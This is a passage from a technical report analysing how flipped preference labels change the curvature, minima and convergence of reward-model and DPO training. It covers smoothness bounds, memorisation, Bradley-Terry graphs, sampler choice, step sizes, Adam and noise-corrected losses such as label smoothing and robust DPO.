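In the linear model, flipping more labels always increases the curvature at the minimum. With two weights, the curvature rises until about 18% of labels are wrong and then falls, because a smaller fitted gap needs smaller weights, which make the gap less sensitive to each weight. Flips therefore never lower the curvature at the minimum with respect to the gap, but they can lower it with respect to a neural network's parameters.

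### Bounding the smoothness constant

Suppose that the length of ∇ĝ never exceeds G and that no eigenvalue of ∇²ĝ exceeds M in absolute value. The outer product has a largest eigenvalue of at most G², and σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) is at most 1/4. The factor σ(u) − y lies between −1 and 1. Adding the two contributions gives

L ≤ G²/(4τ²) + M/τ

This bound holds for every pair and label, so it also holds for their average. For the expected loss with flips, it can be reduced from M/τ to (1 − ε)M/τ, because p̃ lies between ε and 1 − ε, so |σ(u) − p̃| is at most 1 − ε.

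G and M usually exist only within a limited region of parameter space. In the two-weight network, G² is 18 if neither weight exceeds 3 in absolute value, and M is 1. At τ = 1, the bound is 5.5 for a single label and 5.4 for the expected loss with 10% of labels flipped, so the noise makes almost no difference to the guaranteed step size.

The loss temperature matters more. Raising τ from 1 to 10 over the same region reduces the outer-product part of the Hessian from 4.5 to 0.045, but reduces the gap-curvature part, which contains the label, only from 1 to 0.1. The gap-curvature part may therefore be the larger one at the small β that developers often use in DPO. Because the two parts scale differently with τ, changing the learning rate cannot exactly undo a change of temperature in a neural model.

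The appendix by Chowdhury and colleagues bounds a similar Hessian from below. They limit the gradient of each response's score to α₁ and the score's Hessian to α₂, which makes G = 2α₁ and M = 2α₂. In their notation the upper bound above is β²α₁² + 2βα₂. Their own bound concerns their noise-corrected loss, multiplied by 1 − 2ε. In every direction, the Hessian of that loss is at least

(1 − 2ε)β²m × (average of ∇ĝ∇ĝᵀ) − 2βα₂

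where m is again the smallest value of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) that their limits allow. The amount they subtract, 2βα₂, is exactly the M/τ of the upper bound. To get the Hessian of the corrected loss itself, one has to divide by 1 − 2ε. The outer-product part then no longer depends on the flip rate, but the possible negative curvature grows to 2βα₂/(1 − 2ε), which is five times as large at a flip rate of 40% as without flips.

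If a model has more parameters than training pairs, the average of ∇ĝ∇ĝᵀ is zero in some directions, so this lower bound does not rule out negative curvature there. The same obstacle affects their guarantee on the estimated parameters, which for neural policies contains an error term that depends on α₂ and does not shrink as the number of labels grows.

### One label for each pair

The minima in the table are for the expected loss. A developer with one label per pair instead minimises the empirical loss, the average loss over the recorded labels.

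During a single pass over randomly ordered data, the difference hardly matters. Every step uses a new pair and a new label, so the gradient equals, on average, the gradient of the expected loss. From the second pass onwards, the same labels recur and the model can begin to fit each one individually. Reward models are usually trained for only one pass, which keeps them closer to the expected loss than their size would suggest.

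Suppose a reward model can order every pair as labelled, including the flipped pairs, so the data are separable. If its last layer is linear, doubling that layer's weights doubles every gap in the labelled direction and lowers the loss on every pair. Repeated doubling brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite setting of the parameters minimises it. As the gaps grow, the curvature that noise gave the expected loss also disappears. With 10% flips, the expected loss on a clear-cut pair has a curvature of 0.09 in the scaled gap at its minimum. The loss on a memorised label with a scaled gap of 10 has a curvature of only 0.000045, whether the label is right or wrong.

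The number of features largely determines whether data are separable. Thomas Cover showed that a linear model with d weights has an even chance of fitting 2d coin-toss labels exactly, provided the feature differences are in general position. A linear layer on 4,096 features, a common width for language models with seven or eight billion parameters, would therefore have an even chance of fitting 8,192 pairs. The limit is higher for real data, because informative labels are easier to fit than coin tosses, and training the whole network raises it further.

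Pan and colleagues warn of this memorisation in pointwise training, where each response has its own rating, but it can also happen with pairs. Its extent depends on how much the pairs have in common. In the noisy simulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the labels stayed fixed throughout training, yet the scaling trend from the noiseless runs persisted with a slightly looser fit. The paper tentatively suggests that errors average out over many comparisons, which would be hard to reconcile with a model that had simply memorised them.

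### The graph of wins

For a Bradley-Terry model with a separate score for each item, the Zermelo-Ford condition that Bong and Rinaldo recall can also be stated using a graph. The graph has an arrow from one item to another whenever the first has beaten the second at least once. The loss has a finite minimizer exactly when every item can be reached from every other by following arrows.

Suppose three responses have the true order A, B, C, and labellers compare each pair once. Without errors, A beats both B and C, so the loss keeps falling as A's score rises. If the label on A and C is flipped, the preferences form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The loss then has a finite minimum, where all three responses have the same score by symmetry, so the ranking is lost. The minimum is well-conditioned, with curvature 0.25 in every direction except the flat one, in which all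 scores rise together.

Flipping either of the other labels would not have done this. If B beats A, B is unbeaten and its score goes to infinity. If C beats B, the same happens to A.

More data reduces the damage. Suppose labellers compare each pair ten times and only one of the thirty labels is wrong, in favour of C over A. The labels again form a circle, and the loss is lowest when A scores 2.31 above B and B scores 2.31 above C. These gaps are finite, even though all the labels within each of those two pairs agree, because they must add up to the gap between A and C, which the wrong label keeps finite.

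Bong and Rinaldo also give a condition, based on the Fisher information, that makes a finite estimate likely and can be checked before any labels are collected. For 100 items, meeting it guarantees a finite estimate with a probability of at least 80%. If all the items are equally good, comparing each of the 4,950 pairs once is enough. If gaps can be as large as 8, a cautious calculation that treats every pair like the most one-sided one requires about 275 comparisons of each pair. These figures are sufficient, not necessary, but they show how rare upsets become when gaps are large. Label flips make upsets more common, since even the worst item then wins at least a share ε of its comparisons.

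A typical preference dataset has each response in only one pair, so it cannot meet the condition for separate scores, because each pair has a single arrow and no other arrows form a path back. In a linear model with shared features, a finite minimum exists if no change of weights moves some gaps towards their labels without moving any others away from theirs.

### How a model memorises a wrong label

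Suppose ten pairs each differ by one unit of conciseness, and nine labels favour the more concise response while the tenth is flipped. A model whose only feature is conciseness cannot satisfy all ten labels. Its weight settles at log 9 = 2.20, where the loss has a curvature of 0.09.

Suppose we now add a feature for a rare word that occurs only in the concise response of the flipped pair. If the weight on conciseness is c and the weight on the rare word is −2c, the flipped pair has a gap of c − 2c = −c, which agrees with its label. The other nine pairs have a gap of c, which agrees with their labels too. The data are now separable, so both weights can grow without limit.

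The wrong label no longer limits the weight on conciseness, so the model ranks most new pairs correctly but with too much confidence. It now fits the wrong label through the weight on the rare word. As a result, it will rank a new response that contains the word below one that is one unit less concise, although the word has nothing to do with quality.

Gradient descent learns the common feature first. When both weights are zero, the loss is eight times as steep along conciseness as along the rare word. A run that stops early therefore learns mostly what the labels have in common, while a longer run also fits the exception.

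Filtering the data can also remove the finite minimum. Pan and colleagues propose a training method that discards a set share of the data, choosing the labels that conflict most with those of similar responses. In the conciseness example, such a filter would drop the flipped pair and leave nine labels that all agree. The data would be better, but the loss would have no finite minimum, so the developer would need a penalty, early stopping or another way to keep the gaps from growing.

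### Which minimum noisy training finds

Unlike the smoothness constant, flatness depends on where training ends, and a neural network may have many minima. In the two-weight network with 10% flips, the settings (1.48, 1.48) and (10, 0.22) give the same gap and the same expected loss, but their curvatures are 0.40 and 9.0.

Researchers have asked whether label noise steers training towards the flatter of such minima. Label-noise gradient descent draws fresh label noise at each step. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) review earlier theory, including a 2021 proof by Damian, Ma and Lee that such training favours flat minima. They point out that the earlier results all concern models with a single output.

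Their own explanation starts from the noise in the gradient. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. At a small learning rate γ, it approximately minimises

loss + (γ/4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

Among minima with the same loss, it therefore tends to end at the one where the gradient fluctuates least, which is not necessarily the flattest.

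The paper solves a deep linear network exactly to find when the two coincide. The network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row and is trained with a squared loss to match the outputs of a fixed linear map plus label noise. Sharpness is measured by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. SGD ends at the flattest minimum if and only if the label noise is isotropic, meaning that it has the same variance in every output direction and is uncorrelated between outputs. If the noise is not isotropic, SGD moves to a sharper minimum.

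For a very deep network with two outputs whose noise has standard deviations of 1 and s, the paper's formula gives a final sharpness of (1 + s)²/(4s) times the minimum, which is about 3 at s = 10 and 25 at s = 100. The paper approximates this ratio as s, which has the right trend but leaves out the factor of 4. In its experiments, small nonlinear networks and transformers also ended at sharper points when the label noise was less even, with both squared loss and cross-entropy. Switching a linear network from SGD to the full gradient stopped the sharpening.

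A reward model has only one output that matters for the loss, the reward gap, and noise in a single output is always isotropic. The logistic loss makes the link to flatness exact. When the model matches p̃ on a pair, σ(u) − y has a variance of p̃(1 − p̃), so the gradient from one label has an average squared length of

p̃(1 − p̃)‖∇ĝ‖²/τ²

This is also the trace of the pair's Hessian, so the minimum with the least fluctuation is the flattest one, even if some pairs are noisier than others. In the two-weight network, SGD with fresh labels should therefore drift from (10, 0.22) towards (1.48, 1.48). Flips speed up this drift on clear-cut pairs, whose clean labels hardly vary. They also raise the curvature of every minimum at a given gap, so the final curvature depends on both effects.

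Xu and colleagues allow the label noise to be either fresh or fixed, but if it is fixed, the model must be unable to fit every label exactly. Once a reward model has memorised its labels, σ(u) − y is close to zero on every pair, so the gradient hardly fluctuates and the pull towards flat minima fades. Their theory also covers only small learning rates, and they leave open what happens at larger ones.

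### Sharpness-aware DPO

A developer can also look for flat regions deliberately with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which adjusts the parameters to lower the worst loss within a small radius ρ of them. In practice, SAM takes a step of length ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Each update takes two full passes through the network, which nearly doubles the computation.

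*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes logits-SAM, a version of sharpness-aware minimization that takes less compute. It perturbs only the output layer in the direction that increases the loss. In Mistral-7B, this layer holds 1.8% of the trainable parameters. Each training step then needs only one full pass through the model, and training takes 2–3% longer than without logits-SAM.

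They were motivated by a side effect of DPO rather than by label noise. DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, as long as the rejected one falls further. They analyse this in a classifier with fixed features, where pushing down a rejected answer makes the prediction errors grow fastest in the directions of highest curvature. SAM adds a correction proportional to the square of the curvature, which slows this growth if the uphill step has the right sign.

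With the language model Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM raised DPO's win rate against the human-preferred responses from 56.4% to 60.5% on a dialogue dataset and from 34.8% to 36.6% on a summarisation dataset, as judged by GPT-5-mini. These results are for the best of three values of ρ. At a value 100 times larger, the model did worse than plain DPO on three of four comparisons and about the same on the fourth. With Mistral-7B, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 19.0% to 23.1%.

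Luo and colleagues also measured the trace of the trained Mistral model's Hessian, which was 13,370 after ordinary training and 11,860 with logits-SAM, a reduction of 11%. Logits-SAM therefore found a somewhat flatter point, but comparing one checkpoint per method is not enough to establish that flatness caused the higher win rates.

The main experiments use the public labels unchanged, so they do not show whether the method helps against label flips. It may not, because a wrong label on a single pair reverses the gradient, and with it the uphill step. *NCSAM Noise-Compensated Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Noisy Label Learning* (2026) finds that label noise distorts both the direction and the size of SAM's steps and makes SAM worse at locating flat minima. The paper adds a correction, but it addresses noisy-label learning in general rather than preferences.

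*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It trains models on preference labels with flip rates from 0% to 40% and evaluates them on clean data. One version of its geometry-based method, ShaPO-T, had a higher win rate than DPO at every flip rate. Another version, ShaPO-R, did even better, but it uses an external reward model that the flips do not affect. Its advantage could come from that cleaner signal, so it is weak evidence about flatness.

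### The missing measurement

No published work appears to have measured the Hessian of a reward model at several flip rates. The closest measurements, by Luo and colleagues and in *Learning Where It Matters*, compare training methods rather than flip rates. *Learning Where It Matters* also examines only the output layer and cautions that its results do not describe the full model's curvature.

Such an experiment would have to measure the outer-product and gap-curvature terms separately, since flips affect them differently, and repeat the measurements during training. After one pass, flips should have kept the gaps on clear-cut pairs smaller and the outer-product weights on those pairs larger. After enough passes to fit every label, the weights on both terms should be close to zero at any flip rate. A single measurement at the end of a long run could therefore miss an effect of label noise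 on curvature that was large earlier.

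## How fast training converges, and to what

Flipped labels can make gradient descent converge sooner on a preference pair, but they also move the point it converges to. Comparing the convergence speeds of two runs therefore means little without knowing which minimum each run is approaching.

### One pair, with and without flips

In this example, every error-free label for a pair favours the first response. The loss temperature is 1, the fitted gap starts at zero, and gradient descent updates the gap directly to reduce the expected loss, with a step size γ of 1.

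Without flips, each step adds σ(−u) to the gap u, which is close to e^(−u) once the gap is large. The gap therefore grows like log t, where t is the number of steps. The loss is also close to e^(−u), so it falls like 1/t. After 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, the gap is about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9, and the loss is about 0.10, 0.010 and 0.001.

With flips, the loss has a minimum at log((1 − ε)/ε), where its curvature λ is ε(1 − ε) for this pair. Close to the minimum, the slope is λ times the remaining distance, so each step multiplies that distance by 1 − γλ. Optimisation theorists call this geometric decline linear convergence because the logarithm of the error falls linearly with the number of steps.

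| Flip rate | Gap at the minimum | Steps per hundredfold reduction in error, near the minimum | Steps from zero to within 1% of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.60 | 463 | 314 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 49 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 20 | 19 |

Label flips similarly speed up convergence when labellers sometimes prefer the worse response without any error. At a true gap of 4 and a labeller temperature of 1, a hundredfold reduction takes 258 steps without flips and 43 steps with a 10% flip rate.

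These counts measure each run against its own minimum, and the faster run ends at a smaller gap. The order reverses when the runs are measured against a fixed target. The run with clean labels passes a gap of 2 after 8 steps, the run with 10% flips needs 19, and the run with 30% flips never reaches it. At any u, the push towards a larger gap is p̃ − σ(u), and flips reduce p̃, so on this pair they cannot bring the model to any positive gap sooner. A training loss that levels off early, as it does here at 0.33 with 10% flips, therefore does not show that the model has learned the true gap quickly.

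### When the model can fit every label

The slow logarithmic growth also occurs with many features if the data are separable. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025) reviews the results for logistic regression, which has the same loss as a linear reward model. With any constant step size, the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the maximum-margin separator. The margin is the smallest gap in the labelled direction, and this separator has the largest margin of any weight vector of length 1. Large steps may make the loss oscillate at first, but a step size chosen for the length of the run can make it fall as 1/t² instead of 1/t.

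Label noise can shrink the margin. In the earlier example of ten conciseness pairs, the model memorises the one wrong label through a rare word. With all labels correct, the maximum-margin separator puts all its weight on conciseness, and the margin is 1. With the wrong label, the weights on conciseness and the rare word end in the ratio 1 to −2, and the margin falls to 0.45. After a large number of steps t, the loss is about 1/(γ × margin² × t), so reaching the same low loss takes five times as many steps with the wrong label.

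The final direction depends only on which labels the data contain, not on how often each kind occurs, so one wrong label in ten thousand would lead to the same ratio of 1 to −2 as one in ten. The share of wrong labels does affect how long the weights take to approach that ratio, and they approach it very slowly. With one wrong label in ten and a step size of 1, the weight on the rare word is about −1.7 times the weight on conciseness after 1,000 steps and −1.9 times after a million. Stopping early therefore keeps some of the protection that a large majority of correct labels offers.

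A higher loss temperature leaves the separator unchanged but, as with a single pair, slows the run at a fixed step size.

### The largest usable step

When labels conflict on shared features and the minimum is finite, too large a step size can keep gradient descent from converging. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) studies step sizes between two thresholds. Below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature anywhere, gradient descent converges from every starting point. Above 2/λ, where λ is now the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the minimum, the minimum is unstable, so even a run that starts next to it moves away. One of the paper's datasets contains n − 1 copies of an example and one copy with the opposite sign, which is the one-pair problem with a flip rate of 1/n.

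| Flip rate | Guaranteed step, 2/L | Critical step, 2/λ | Steps from zero to within 1% of the minimum at γ = 1/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 202 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 9.5 | 2 |

Label flips leave the guaranteed step size unchanged and lower the critical one, so a developer who uses large step sizes has a narrower range between the two with noisy labels than with clean ones. People expect the opposite from a "smoother" loss. For a linear reward, raising the loss temperature multiplies both thresholds by τ².

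The last column also shows how much of the earlier speed difference came from holding the step size at 1. At a flip rate of 1%, a step size of 1/λ cuts the number of steps from 314 to 47. Most of those 47 steps correct the first one, which overshoots to a gap of 49.

When the step size is just above the critical value, gradient descent alternates between two points. Larger steps produce cycles of four and eight points and eventually chaos. Meng and colleagues ran gradient descent with a step size of 35 from two starting points on a synthetic dataset of twelve examples with random labels. One run reached a cycle of two points and the other a cycle of eight.

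Training can cycle even when the step size is below the critical value. The same 2024 paper proves that with a single feature, any step size up to 1/λ converges from every starting point, but for every step size between 1/λ and 2/λ, some dataset produces a cycle. With more features, cycles can occur even below 1/λ. The paper constructs these cycles by adding a few examples with very large feature values, which affect the gradient only in some regions and push the parameters back whenever they enter those regions. A preference dataset could contain similar examples if a few pairs differed hugely in length and the reward model used raw length as a feature.

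In a follow-up paper, Meng and colleagues examine whether equal feature lengths remove the problem. With one feature they do, and training then converges from every starting point at any step size below 2/λ. The one-pair problem is such a case, so the critical step sizes in the table are exact. With more features, equal lengths are not enough, and a dataset in 5,000 dimensions produced a cycle of 13 points at a step size of 0.95/λ. But if the examples are spread evenly over a sphere, the expected loss has no such cycles, whatever the probability of each label given the features, and this includes any pattern of label flips. The counterexamples depend on a very skewed set of examples, which noisy labels alone do not create.

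### Separate scores for each response

For a Bradley-Terry model with one score per item, the pattern of comparisons sets the rate. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2019), in *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data*, show that each step of gradient descent removes at least the fraction

2c × a/d

of the excess loss. Here d is the largest number of comparisons that any item takes part in, and a is the algebraic connectivity, which measures how well the comparisons tie all the items together. If labellers compare every pair among 100 items equally often, a/d is about 1. If they compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, it is about 0.0005, so the bound requires some 2,000 times as many steps.

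Neither a nor d depends on which response won, so label flips affect the guaranteed rate through c. This is the smallest value of σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) over the range of scores, and it shrinks exponentially as the largest gap grows. For two responses with a true gap of 8, a 10% flip rate improves the guaranteed rate near the minimum by a factor of about 270, but training converges to a gap of 2.19 instead of 8.

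Zermelo's algorithm, from 1929, dispenses with a step size. It repeatedly sets each item's strength (the exponential of its score) to

number of wins / sum over opponents of (comparisons with that opponent / sum of the two strengths)

Vojnovic and colleagues prove that Zermelo's algorithm also converges geometrically, with the same ratio a/d and a constant that shrinks faster as the scores spread out. They also find that a weak prior on the strengths, which guarantees a finite answer even when the data do not, can slow the algorithm by orders of magnitude. If labellers compare two responses ten times and each response wins at least once, Zermelo's formula gives the exact ratio of strengths in one step. With a Gamma prior whose shape parameter is 1.01, each hundredfold improvement in the objective takes about 1,150 steps. The ratio is still final after the first step, and the remaining steps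 only adjust the strengths' common scale, which doesn't affect any preference probability. Vojnovic and colleagues fix the slowdown by rescaling the strengths after every step.

Convergence can also depend on the order of updates. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, study a newer family of updates that Mark Newman proposed, and compare changing all strengths at once with changing them one after another. For two responses, Newman's preferred version sets each response's strength to its opponent's strength times its own ratio of wins to losses. If the first response wins nine of ten comparisons and both strengths start equal, updating the first and then the second immediately gives the correct strength ratio of 9. Updating both at once makes the ratio alternate between 81 and 1 forever. Han and colleagues prove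 that one-after-another updates always converge from a start near the solution, while simultaneous updates may fail, for instance when the outcomes depart strongly from the Bradley-Terry model. Uniform flips depart from that model, but it is unclear how many would cause a failure.

### DPO with a log-linear policy

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, use the PL inequality to bound the convergence of DPO when the policy is log-linear and its parameters have limited length. With n pairs and a step size proportional to 1/β², the squared error after t steps is at most a constant times

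(1/β)(1 − β/n)^t

The formula suggests that a β ten times smaller requires about ten times as many steps, and so does ten times as much data.

Gradient descent on this loss need not behave that way. Duplicating every pair doubles n and halves the guaranteed rate, but leaves the average loss and every gradient step unchanged. The dependence on β is also an artefact of the bound when β only rescales the parameters, because a step size proportional to 1/β² then cancels the effect of changing β.

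Nika and colleagues prove a similar rate of (1 − 1/n)^t for reward models, but their proof fails when labels contradict each other. It requires a lower bound on the length of the average gradient, which they derive by adding up the squared lengths of the gradients from single pairs, ignoring that gradients can cancel. If nine labels on a pair favor one option and a tenth favors the other, the gradients cancel completely at a fitted gap of 2.20, but the bound is still positive.

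Convergence is still geometric in that case because, on any bounded region, the loss is strongly convex in every direction that the feature differences cover. The condition number bound containing cosh²(G/2τ) gives a rate that does not involve n. Label flips and temperature can change that rate only through G/τ, the range of the scaled gaps.

### Choosing pairs to equalise the curvature

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) speeds up gradient descent by changing how often each pair appears, which evens out the curvature. The analysis gives every response its own logit and assumes exact gradients, unflipped Bradley-Terry labels and rewards between 0 and 1.

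If the sampler draws both responses uniformly, the difference between any true reward gap and the scaled gap is at most 0.588^T after T steps. In some cases, uniform sampling converges no faster than geometrically. Two mixed samplers converge quadratically, so each step roughly squares the error. The bound is 0.5^(2^T − 1) if the true rewards guide the sampler and 0.611^(2^T − 1) if the current policy does. After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling, 5 × 10^−10 for the reward-guided sampler and 2 × 10^−7 for the policy-guided sampler.

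The mixed samplers combine uniform draws with draws that favour a strong response against a weak one. Together these give a pair with gap u a weight proportional to

2 + e^u + e^(−u) = 1/(σ(u)(1 − σ(u)))

which exactly cancels the curvature of the sigmoid. One step size then suits every pair. With only two responses, the policy-guided version is Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature.

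Label flips change the curvature at the minimum from p*(1 − p*) to p̃(1 − p̃). With two responses, the policy-guided mixed sampler still converges quadratically, to the shrunken gap, because it uses the current fitted gap. The reward-guided mixed sampler still divides by the clean curvature, p*(1 − p*). At a true gap of 1 and a flip rate of 10%, each step near the minimum therefore multiplies the error by about −0.1, so convergence is still fast. At a true gap of 4, which is outside the range the theorem covers, the same flip rate gives a factor of −4.7 and the gap never settles. Dividing by the clean curvature there amounts to a step size of 57, well above the critical step size of 20.

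Shi and colleagues prove that when the gradient is noisy, the mixed samplers quickly reduce the error to at most 14 times the scale of the noise, provided that scale is small. The policy-guided version also has to reject some pairs with large gaps. They have no such guarantee for uniform sampling.

They also trained language models with a practical version of the policy-guided sampler. On the Safe-RLHF dataset, its win rate against the starting model after three rounds was 80.7%, compared with 78.3% for plain on-policy sampling, where the current policy generates both responses, and 73.3% for ordinary DPO. A fixed reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment does not test the effect of flipped labels. Plain on-policy sampling achieved most of the gain over ordinary DPO, which suggests that fresh responses mattered more than equal curvature.

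### Choosing pairs by reward margin

A developer can go further and train only on the pairs that the model fits worst. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, compare uniform sampling with always choosing the pair whose true and fitted gaps differ most. Each response again has its own logit, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and both methods use their best learning rate. Selection then reduces the error by any given factor in less than half as many expected steps as uniform sampling. Intuitively, uniform sampling uses many steps on pairs whose fitted gaps are already nearly right.

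The theorem requires the true gap, but a developer has to use the labels or a reward model's estimate instead. The selection rule then tends to pick pairs where that substitute is wrong. In one pair described by Huang and colleagues, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the language model scored the correct one 5.5 higher. The difference of 11.7 was nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the rule would have ranked this mislabelled pair among the most valuable.

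If the true gap is 4, the labeller temperature is 1 and the flip rate is 10%, then 11.4% of labels favour the worse response, and 86% of those are flips. If a model already orders such pairs correctly, selecting the labels that contradict it most raises the share of flipped labels from 10% to 86%. This selection halves the number of steps on clean data, but here it would mostly train the model on flipped labels.

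Their practical score avoids this by subtracting the absolute value of the language model's gap from the absolute value of the reward model's gap. The mislabelled pair then scores only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. In tests on two language models and two benchmarks, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 to 7.1 points. However, the theorem does not cover this score. Because the score ignores signs, it is also low for a pair that the language model gets confidently wrong and the reward model gets right.

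### The noise floor of stochastic gradients

The results so far mostly apply to exact gradients. In practice, each step estimates the gradient from the labels of one pair or a small batch, so the parameters keep moving after they reach the minimum.

At the minimum of the one-pair problem, the gradient from a single label averages zero and, as before, has a variance equal to the curvature λ = p̃(1 − p̃). Let e be the distance from the minimum. To a first approximation, one step gives

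e_new = (1 − γλ)e + γ × (random error with variance λ)

If V is the variance of e after many steps, it must satisfy V = (1 − γλ)²V + γ²λ. Solving for V gives

V = γ/(2 − γλ) = γ/(2 − γp̃(1 − p̃))

For small steps, the variance V of the fitted gap is close to γ/2 at any flip rate. With γ = 0.1, the gap's standard deviation is about 0.22 whether 1% or 30% of labels are wrong. Flips increase the variance of the gradient, but they also increase the curvature that pulls the gap back by the same factor. Averaging over batches of B labels divides V by about B.

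The floor on the loss does depend on the flip rate. The expected excess loss is about λV/2. At γ = 0.1, this is 0.0002 when 1% of labels are flipped and 0.005 when 30% are.

The error in the recovered true gap also grows, even for a developer who knows the flip rate and reverses the shrinkage exactly. Near the minimum, an error in the fitted gap turns into an error in the true gap that is larger by the factor

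p̃(1 − p̃) / ((1 − 2ε)p*(1 − p*))

with both temperatures at 1. At a true gap of 4, the factor is 1 without flips and 7.2 with a flip rate of 10%, so a standard deviation of 0.22 becomes 1.6. Large errors cannot even be converted. About a quarter of the time, the fitted gap lies above the cap of 2.20, which no true gap could produce. Losses that correct for flips during training do not avoid the problem, because they make the gradient itself more variable.

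Reducing the step size over time removes the floor, but a flat minimum then makes convergence much slower. If the step size at step t is 10/t, the average distance from the minimum shrinks like t^(−10λ). For a clear-cut pair with 10% flips, halving that distance takes about twice the current total number of steps, compared with about 1,100 times the current total with 1% flips. The larger curvature from more flips therefore speeds up convergence, but again only to the shrunken gap.

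### One pass with an adaptive optimiser

Developers usually train a neural reward model for a single pass over the data with Adam or a similar optimiser. Several of these results do not hold in this setting, even approximately.

A pass over 60,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 940 steps, and the learning rate typically falls towards zero by the end. Such a run is too short to approach the maximum-margin separator, and it may not reach the stationary variance either. The flatness of the loss near its minimum also matters less if training stops well before reaching it.

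The critical step size of 2/λ does not carry over to neural networks trained with Adam, because λ belongs to a minimum that training may never reach, and Adam in effect gives each parameter its own step size. Even under plain gradient descent, neural networks behave differently from linear models. Meng and colleagues cite experiments in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian hovers at or slightly above 2/γ, where γ is the learning rate, while the loss continues to fall. The curvature measured during training can therefore reflect the learning rate as much as the labels.

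Adam also changes the rates for a single pair. Without label flips, the gradient shrinks as the gap grows, but Adam's rescaling largely cancels this. The gap therefore grows by roughly the learning rate at each step, instead of growing like log t, until the gradient becomes smaller than a constant that Adam adds to the divisor.

With flips and one label per step, the gradient at the minimum has a typical size of √λ, so Adam's effective step is γ/√λ. The error shrinks at a rate of about γ√λ per step instead of γλ. Going from 1% to 10% flips therefore speeds up convergence about threefold, compared with ninefold for plain gradient descent. The stationary variance becomes about γ/(2√λ), which now depends on the flip rate. At the same learning rate, it is about a fifth as large with 30% flips as with 1%.

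The theorems on samplers and margin selection are limited to models that give each response its own logit, where a step on one pair changes only the gaps that involve its two responses. In a neural model, the same step changes the scores of many other responses, and weighting each pair by its own curvature no longer makes the curvature equal in every direction.

In a single pass over the data, progress from the starting point matters more than the convergence rate near the minimum. Flipped labels reduce the average slope at the starting point, so a 10% flip rate cuts early progress under plain gradient descent by a fifth. Adam can offset this loss by rescaling the gradient. In a batch of 64 clear-cut pairs that all push the same parameter in the same direction, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones so reliably that Adam restores the gradient to nearly its full effect. Real batches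 mix pairs that pull in different directions, and Adam restores less of the lost slope when more of the gradient's size comes from that disagreement.

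## Losses that correct for noise and the landscapes they create

When some labels are flipped, minimizing the logistic loss produces gaps that are too small, and it can misorder responses when pairs share features. Researchers have proposed several other losses to prevent this. Some have their minimum at the true gap, others preserve only the order of the responses, and one popular loss shrinks the gaps further. The losses also differ substantially in curvature.

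In the formulas below, u is the scaled gap in the direction of the recorded label, so u is positive when the model ranks the pair as the label does. Both temperatures are 1. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), and its curvature is k(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)).

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing counts each recorded label as correct with weight 1 − α and as wrong with weight α:

loss = −(1 − α) log σ(u) − α log σ(−u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) + αu

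This becomes conservative DPO when applied to DPO, and Chowdhury and colleagues trace it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. The added term is linear, so the curvature is still k(u) and the guaranteed step size is still 8.

The linear term that smoothing adds to the loss slopes the same way as the one that flips add to the expected loss. Smoothing therefore adds to the effect of the flips instead of cancelling it. With flip rate ε and smoothing parameter α, the minimum is where a total flip rate of ε + α − 2εα would put it. If both are 0.2, the total is 0.32. A pair on which every error-free label favours the same response then has a fitted gap of 0.75, compared with 1.39 under flips alone.

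Unlike real flips, smoothing adds no randomness. In this example, the slope from a single label has a variance of 0.058 with smoothing. Raising the flip rate to 32% without smoothing would give the same minimum but a variance of 0.218.

Smoothing also gives the loss on each label a finite minimum, at a gap of log((1 − α)/α), where the curvature is α(1 − α). Flipped labels produce that curvature only in the expected loss, where labels on the same pair conflict. With smoothing at α = 0.2, a model that memorises its labels stops at a gap of 1.39, which limits the damage from memorising a wrong label.

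However, smoothing adds to the distortion when pairs share features. In the earlier example with correctness and conciseness, a 10% flip rate made the model prefer a concise wrong answer by 0.28. Smoothing with α = 0.1 raises this error to 0.39.

### The unbiased correction

Chowdhury and colleagues subtract the reversed label instead of adding it, and call the result robust DPO:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(u) + ε log σ(−u)] / (1 − 2ε) = log(1 + e^(−u)) − εu/(1 − 2ε)

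Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the logistic loss on the clean label, so the expected loss has its minimum at the true gap. The curvature is again k(u).

The same correction works for other losses, but it does not always preserve their shape. For a loss ℓ, the corrected curvature is [(1 − ε)ℓ″(u) − εℓ″(−u)]/(1 − 2ε), which equals ℓ″(u) only if the curvature is the same at u and −u. Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest the correction for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), which lacks this symmetry. The correction gives the hinge loss a concave kink at u = −1, so it is no longer convex.

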